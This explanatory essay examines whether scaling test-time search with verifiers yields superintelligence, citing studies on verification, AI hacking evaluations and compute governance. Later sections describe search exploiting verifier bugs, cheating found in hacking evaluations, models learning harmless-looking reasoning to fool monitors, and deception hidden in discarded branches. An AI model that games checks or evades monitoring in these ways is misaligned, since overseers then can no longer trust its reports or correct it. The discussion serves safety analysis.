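The self-check did best on all four tests, though each score comes from a single run and there were only 15 AIME problems. On one AIME problem, only one of the 200 solutions reached the correct answer, 601, while 124 ended with 1. The self-check rated the correct solution 98% and those 124 no higher than 36%.

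Zhao and colleagues found that the model became better at choosing a correct solution as the number of candidates grew, even though more candidates could have made checking harder by adding wrong solutions that look right. They looked only at problems where at least one candidate was correct, and each candidate got the same number of checks. They suggest that a larger pool is more likely to contain a correct solution that is also rigorous and clearly written, and therefore easier to recognize.

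This differs from the earlier arithmetic because that assumed a fixed standard for acceptance, while choosing the highest score raises the standard as the pool grows. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is correct, and a strict standard accepts half of the correct candidates but only one in 10,000 of the wrong ones. Then 83% of accepted answers are correct, compared with 9% for the 1% verifier. With 100 candidates, a solver this strict would usually accept nothing. With 10,000, it would accept about five correct answers and one wrong one.

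More search can therefore make a stricter check possible, if the verifier scores the best correct solutions above the best wrong ones. This was usually true for Gemini on these tests. Pass-or-fail unit tests can't work this way, because they don't distinguish one passing program from another. Yu and colleagues trained verifiers that give scores, but the solutions these verifiers ranked highest were barely better, and sometimes worse, when there were more candidates.

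The instructions also mattered. Zhao and colleagues report that leading models of the time checked solutions remarkably poorly without such instructions.

### Learning from a verifier or copying searches

Verifiers also provide feedback for training, and the evidence for this use is stronger. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of teaching a model to use a budget of H tokens. In one, the model copies n successful records of reasoning, which may include wrong turns and corrections. In the other, it writes n attempts of its own and learns from labels marking each as a success or failure. A model scores one point for every token left in the budget when it finds the answer, so finding it sooner earns a higher score.

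With a budget of H tokens and n training examples, any copying method can provably fall short of a good expert by about H/√n, while a simple method that learns from a verifier's labels provably falls short by at most about H/n. If the training data grow with the budget, so that n = H, the shortfalls are √H and 1. For a budget of 10,000 tokens, that is 100 points against 1, ignoring constants. The advantage of learning from a verifier therefore keeps growing as models reason for longer.

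The proof has two conditions:

- **Correct solutions to the same problem vary a lot in length.** This makes them hard to copy.
- **The base model has a reasonable chance of writing a solution clearly better than its average.** Labels can't point it toward solutions that it never writes.

The proof doesn't assume that learning to check is easier than learning to solve, so verifiers can be useful in training even where the generation-verification gap is small.

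Setlur and colleagues tested two Llama models on the MATH problems, comparing copying with using a trained verifier to pick the best of several attempts. The verifier method reached the same accuracy with about an eighth of the test-time compute, or with less than a sixth of the training data. Copying did better on problems whose solutions varied little, as the theory suggests.

This supports the Diligent Learner's practice of labeling its own attempts instead of copying a teacher's searches, though the labels have to be right. In a simpler experiment by the same researchers, the verifier became less accurate as the outputs got longer. They suspect the model had begun to exploit the verifier's mistakes. Training the verifier on more data as the budget grew helped avoid this.

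### Bounding the error at each step

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say that a model can learn the validator from examples, and they refer to their earlier work on *PAC reasoning* for the details. The idea is to keep the chance of an error at each step so low that the whole chain is probably right.

If a chain has T steps and each has at most an ε/T chance of containing an undetected error, the chance of an undetected error anywhere in the chain is at most ε. This holds even if errors at different steps are related. For example, a 1,000-step argument will be free of undetected errors at least 99% of the time if each step has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing one.

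To use this, someone first has to divide the reasoning into steps that can each be checked, then show that the error rate is that low. Being 95% sure that it is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 test steps without a failure, and somebody must know whether each step is correct. Repeated checks make this easier. If a check misses one error in ten, five independent checks together miss one in 100,000. But five checks by the same language model probably aren't independent, because the model may misunderstand the same point every time. Using different methods is safer, such as deriving a formula and also testing it with a program.

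The test steps must also resemble the steps a search will produce. A search keeps proposing steps until one passes. Suppose 80% of the proposed steps contain an error, and the checker misses one error in 1,000. For every 1,000 proposals, it accepts 200 good steps and 0.8 bad ones, so about 0.4% of the accepted steps are wrong. A 1,000-step chain built from them would be free of errors only 2% of the time.

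PAC reasoning is therefore a sensible standard for a checker to meet, but it doesn't supply the ground truth the checker needs to learn from. The company doubleAI credits PAC reasoning for part of its success at speeding up graph software, where engineers can get ground truth by comparing a new program's output with the old one's.

### Proofs, programs, experiments and judgments

Formal proof comes closest to the validator that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume. The main remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't mean what people think it means. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, so a careless translation can turn a hard theorem into an easy one. People therefore have to read the statement and its definitions, but these are usually far shorter than the proof. The mismatch between OpenAI's Lean proof and its written paper on Navier–Stokes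 shows that this reading matters.

Code is harder to check for correctness. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and tests can try only a few of them. If programmers can state exactly what a program should do, they can instead prove that it is correct. This is easy to state for a sorting program, which should output the items it was given in order, but nobody could write down everything a hospital's booking system should do before people start using it.

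In empirical science, checking a hypothesis is often harder than generating one, because experiments take time and can give wrong results. Suppose an experiment detects 80% of true effects and wrongly confirms 5% of false ones, which are common standards in many fields. If 1% of a model's hypotheses are true, only 14% of the confirmed ones will be true. If scientists independently repeat each successful experiment and keep only the hypotheses that pass twice, the figure rises to 72%. With a better model, 10% of whose hypotheses were true, 64% of those confirmed by one experiment would be true.

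Reasoning is hardest to check when it calls for open-ended judgment, such as whether a government should raise interest rates or whether a novel is any good. The usual verifier is a group of people, or a model trained to predict their ratings. People can often recognize a good explanation or a good joke that they couldn't have written, so training on their ratings could help a machine write somewhat better ones than they could. But a rater may prefer a confident mistake to a careful answer, and training on the ratings will then reward confident mistakes. If a machine's judgment were far better than the raters', they might also mark it down whenever it disagreed with them.

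Forecasts are a partial exception, because we eventually learn who was right. But the feedback is slow, and luck affects each result a lot. To reliably tell a forecaster who is right 75% of the time from one who is right 70% of the time, you would need about 1,250 separate yes-or-no questions for each. Advice is harder to check than a forecast, because nobody sees what would have happened if someone had chosen differently.

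### Whether skill at checkable problems carries over

A machine that was superhuman only at proofs and programs would still be extremely valuable, since many of humanity's greatest achievements have come from experts in narrow fields. But to meet Bostrom's standard, its skills would have to carry over to problems without a good verifier.

Some of the checking skills a model learns in mathematics probably carry over to open-ended questions, because most of those questions have checkable parts. A legal argument can fail because it gets a date wrong or contradicts itself, and a model that has learned to find similar errors in mathematics may find them in law too. Zhao and colleagues used the same checking instructions for all four of their tests, and the gain on general reasoning puzzles was one of the largest. But those puzzles have definite answers, so the result shows that checking can carry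 over from one kind of checkable problem to another, which is a much smaller step than from mathematics to politics.

Even within mathematics, learned verifiers can have trouble with unfamiliar problems. Yu and colleagues repeated their experiment on the hardest MATH problems after training only on the four easier levels. With 32 solutions and the verifier that estimates the chance of success, the search's deficit grew from 23.9 to 32.8 points. The generator had missed the same training, so we can't attribute the whole increase to the verifier, and the deficit with the other verifier hardly changed. But if one step up in difficulty can widen the deficit this much, a verifier trained on theorems probably couldn't judge economic policy.

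Searching until something passes may also do harm outside mathematics. A program that submits a million arguments for a false theorem to Lean will never prove it, because no valid proof exists. But a false claim about the economy has many persuasive arguments in its favor, so a model that tries a million and presents the most convincing one could easily be less trustworthy than a model that tries only one.

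## What the answer means for catastrophic risk

If larger reasoning trees do lead to superintelligence, anyone with a good verifier and enough money for computation could get it from an existing model. Nobody would have to train a new one, so there might be little warning. If they don't, extra search only makes models somewhat more reliable, and the danger depends mainly on how good the next models are. If the claim is partly true, extra search improves ability a lot in some fields and very little in others. Governments therefore need to know how much test-time compute (the computation a model uses on a task) can improve ability in each field to choose sensible safety tests and rules.

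### What a larger budget buys in hacking tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has studied this closely for hacking. It estimates a model's *time horizon*, which here means the length of task, measured in hours of a human expert's work, that the model completes 80% of the time. In AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), the best models had a horizon of about 2 hours when each attempt could use 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours when it could use 50 million, so raising the token limit 20-fold lengthened the horizon about sevenfold.

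The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, the longest task in its hacking suite took 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more.

Longer tasks need more tokens, so a small budget cuts off the longest tasks first. The Last Ones, an AISI simulation of a 32-step attack on a company's network, would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it on a budget below 30 million tokens, so a test capped at 2.5 million would have recorded no completions. With up to 100 million tokens, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

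Small token budgets also understate how fast models are improving, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the previous year, AISI's trend in horizon length was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the horizon doubled every five months at the small budget, it would double about every three months at the large one.

These token budgets are cheap. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), a study with the security company Irregular, put the average cost of a run at about $10 with a limit of 50 million tokens, and no run cost more than $60. About 8% of the tasks became solvable only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Success rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled, so each further gain costs more than the last. But at the same price per token, a run with a billion tokens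 would cost about $200, which a criminal gang could afford.

### Ord's argument about training thresholds

The philosopher Toby Ord anticipated much of this in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). Some laws pick out potentially dangerous models by how much computation went into training them. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and a California law uses 10²⁶. Ord suggests, as a rule of thumb, that ten times as much test-time compute is worth about five times as much training. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations and given 10,000 times the usual test-time compute would then perform like one trained with

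10^(24 + 0.7 × 4) = 10^26.8

operations. It would fall below both legal thresholds while performing like a model above them.

Some of the effects Ord describes would reduce risk. If every answer needs 100 times as much computation, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. The first human-level systems might then be scarce and cost more than human workers, which would give governments time to study them. Stealing a model would also be less useful to a thief who couldn't afford to run it widely.

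But a thief may want only a few answers. Ord (2025) gives the example of information needed to obtain chemical or biological weapons in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a revised version of the essay. Someone who needs help with one such task can spend a lot on it, so they can do harm with more models. AISI's $10 runs suggest that cost offers little protection against hacking either.

The revised version would leave training thresholds in place, since the most capable models will probably still be those with the most computation behind them. It suggests that regulators also test what models can do with large test-time compute budgets. The EU's code of practice for advanced models already requires developers to take test-time compute into account.

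Ord also worries about search during training. A company could use search to improve a model's answers, train a new model to give those answers directly, and repeat, much as AlphaGo Zero did with Go. Ord is unsure whether this would work well for language models. If it did, a company could develop a far more capable model without outsiders knowing, because the EU's rules require oversight only when the model reaches the market.

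### Why a large budget can't replace a good model

Ord's rule of thumb uses one exchange rate between training and test-time compute, but the real rate depends on how hard the task is for the model. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Parameters*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2025) sorted 500 competition mathematics problems into five groups by how often a version of Google's PaLM 2 solved them. They then let the model write up to 256 solutions per problem, with a trained verifier guiding the search or choosing among finished answers. Step-by-step search helped on moderately hard problems, but no method made meaningful progress on the hardest fifth, because a few hundred attempts hardly help when each has almost no chance of succeeding. For those problems, a model about 14 times as large was a better use of the computation.

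PaLM 2 is old, and current models would find most of these problems easy. But the researchers defined difficulty relative to the model, so a stronger model could reach the same limit on harder problems. There is some evidence of this in hacking. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving on The Last Ones, apparently because it lacked the necessary skills. Three of the four newer models were still improving at 100 million tokens.

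Even strong systems eventually gain less from each increase in their token budget. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All four kept improving, but past a certain point, starting separate attempts was a better use of tokens than continuing one long run. Separate attempts help only if the system can choose the right one, and *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that choosing was a persistent weakness in its tests of ten leading models.

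A group with a weak model therefore can't match the best one just by paying for more reasoning, so restricting access to the strongest models is worthwhile, though the protection may not last long. In 2026, AISI found that two leading open models, which anyone can download, were only 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models at hacking.

### Superhuman in some fields and ordinary in others

If search works well only where a computer can check the result exactly, we should expect very uneven abilities. McFadyen and colleagues looked for such differences by giving six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, larger budgets than people normally use for each test:

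| Test | Increase in token budget | Average gain, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 |

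The budgets grew by very different factors, so the small gains in software don't show that search is useless there. The mathematics result comes from only 12 problems. But HealthBench stands out because more than 600 times as many tokens raised the score by less than half a point.

The models could write better medical answers than this suggests. When McFadyen and colleagues divided the same budget among ten shorter attempts, the share of cases with at least one answer scoring above the median rose from 50% to 78%. But the researchers used the grades to find the best answer. Within a single run, the models often wrote a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. In medicine, they seem unable to tell which answer to keep.

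If the claim is partly true, AI systems would be superhuman at code and mathematics but no better than people at medicine, strategy or politics. Breaking into computers falls between these two groups. An attack on a piece of software either gives access or doesn't, and an attacker can try it thousands of times on a private copy. But on a live network, a failed attempt may alert the defenders, so the attacker can't always try something else.

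AISI's simulated networks have no defenders, and the model starts with access to them. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) used more realistic networks, some of them defended. GPT-5.5 scored an average of 32% with three attempts, and complete break-ins and avoiding detection remained difficult. These results are useful for seeing which parts of an attack are hard, but GPT-5.5 is no longer the strongest model, so they don't show what the best systems can do now.

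A system like this could be very dangerous without being generally superintelligent, because people could supply the judgment it lacks. A government or criminal group could choose the targets and leave the technical work to thousands of copies of the system, which could attack hospitals, banks and power companies at the same time. It's hard to say whether the attacks would be catastrophic or only very expensive, because that depends on how quickly people could restore the systems they rely on.

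Defenders can use the same search to find flaws in their own software before attackers do, and AISI says some already report significant advances. But defenders also have to install the repairs on every computer, and an attacker may need only one they missed.

Narrow ability could also lead to broader ability. Much of AI research consists of writing programs and measuring how well they work, so a system that was superhuman at coding could help build a more general successor. Poor judgment is itself a danger. A system that is excellent at breaking into computers but bad at recognizing when it shouldn't could do great harm while carrying out an innocent request.

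### How search exploits a flawed check

A search keeps whatever the verifier scores highest, so it selects for the verifier's mistakes as well as for good answers. Suppose one program in 10,000 triggers a bug in the grading software that gives it 100%, while legitimate programs score at most 90%. A search that tests ten programs has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding one that triggers the bug. A search that tests 100,000 will almost certainly find one and select it over every legitimate program.

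Even a simple pass-or-fail check can accept more wrong answers than right ones when right answers are rare. Choosing the highest-scoring answer can be worse, because a larger search may replace a good answer with a bad one that scores higher. Snell and colleagues saw signs of this on their easier problems, where the step-by-step search became less accurate as its budget grew. It sometimes favored repetitive steps that added almost nothing, and sometimes solutions only one or two steps long. They suggest the verifier already judged most of these easy solutions correctly, so a larger search mainly amplified its quirks. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of AI hacking ability.

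None of this requires a system that wants to cause harm. A company might ask a system for the cheapest design for a chemical plant that will pass a safety review. Some designs are cheap because they leave out a precaution that the reviewers don't know to look for. A small search might never find one, but a large search probably will, and it will rank that design above the safe ones. If the company then trains its model on designs that passed, the model will learn to leave out the precaution from the start.

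One remedy is to keep a second, different check out of the search and use it only on the final answer. If answers increasingly pass the first check but fail the second, the search has probably found a flaw in the first. But the second check stops being independent if people keep rerunning the search until an answer passes both.

### When nobody can read the tree

AISI describes a test by Epoch AI in which a model used up to a billion tokens while rebuilding existing software. At 250 words a minute, reading that much text would take about 25 years of full-time work. Token counts often include earlier text that the model reads again at each step, so there may be much less new text. Even if only 1% were new, reading it would take about three months.

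When a system searches for a mathematical proof, people can ignore the discarded branches because Lean can check the path that succeeded. But those branches may contain evidence that matters for safety. If a system considered deceiving its users and then decided against it, the final answer wouldn't reveal this.

Reading a random sample helps only with common problems. If 1% of the steps are worrying, a person who reads 300 of them has a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If one step in a million is worrying, the chance is 0.03%. People therefore need software to find the important parts, so they depend on that software as well as on the verifier. AISI has released Transect, a tool that helps evaluators decide what to read closely and lets them check their interpretation against the original text.

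The counter-argument is that explicit steps are much easier to inspect than computation hidden inside a network. The chess network that played at grandmaster level without searching leaves only a set of move ratings and 270 million parameters to study. A search program can record which lines it searched and how it scored them. People can examine any node, use another model to check it, or delete a branch and see whether the decision changes. If AI systems will become more capable anyway, it may be safer to improve them through written search than through larger networks.

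This argument is strong if the written steps determine the decision, but they don't always. In the four-in-a-row experiments, deleting a model's deeper analysis rarely changed its move, so a reader could spend a long time on reasoning that had almost no effect on the move. Developers could make the problem worse by penalizing a model whenever a monitor flags one of its steps. The monitor would then be another flawed check, and the model might learn to write harmless-looking steps without changing what it does.

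Developers also have a financial reason to remove the steps, because long searches are expensive to run. The retraining that Ord describes would remove the steps. The new model may keep much of the ability, but its users would have no tree to inspect.
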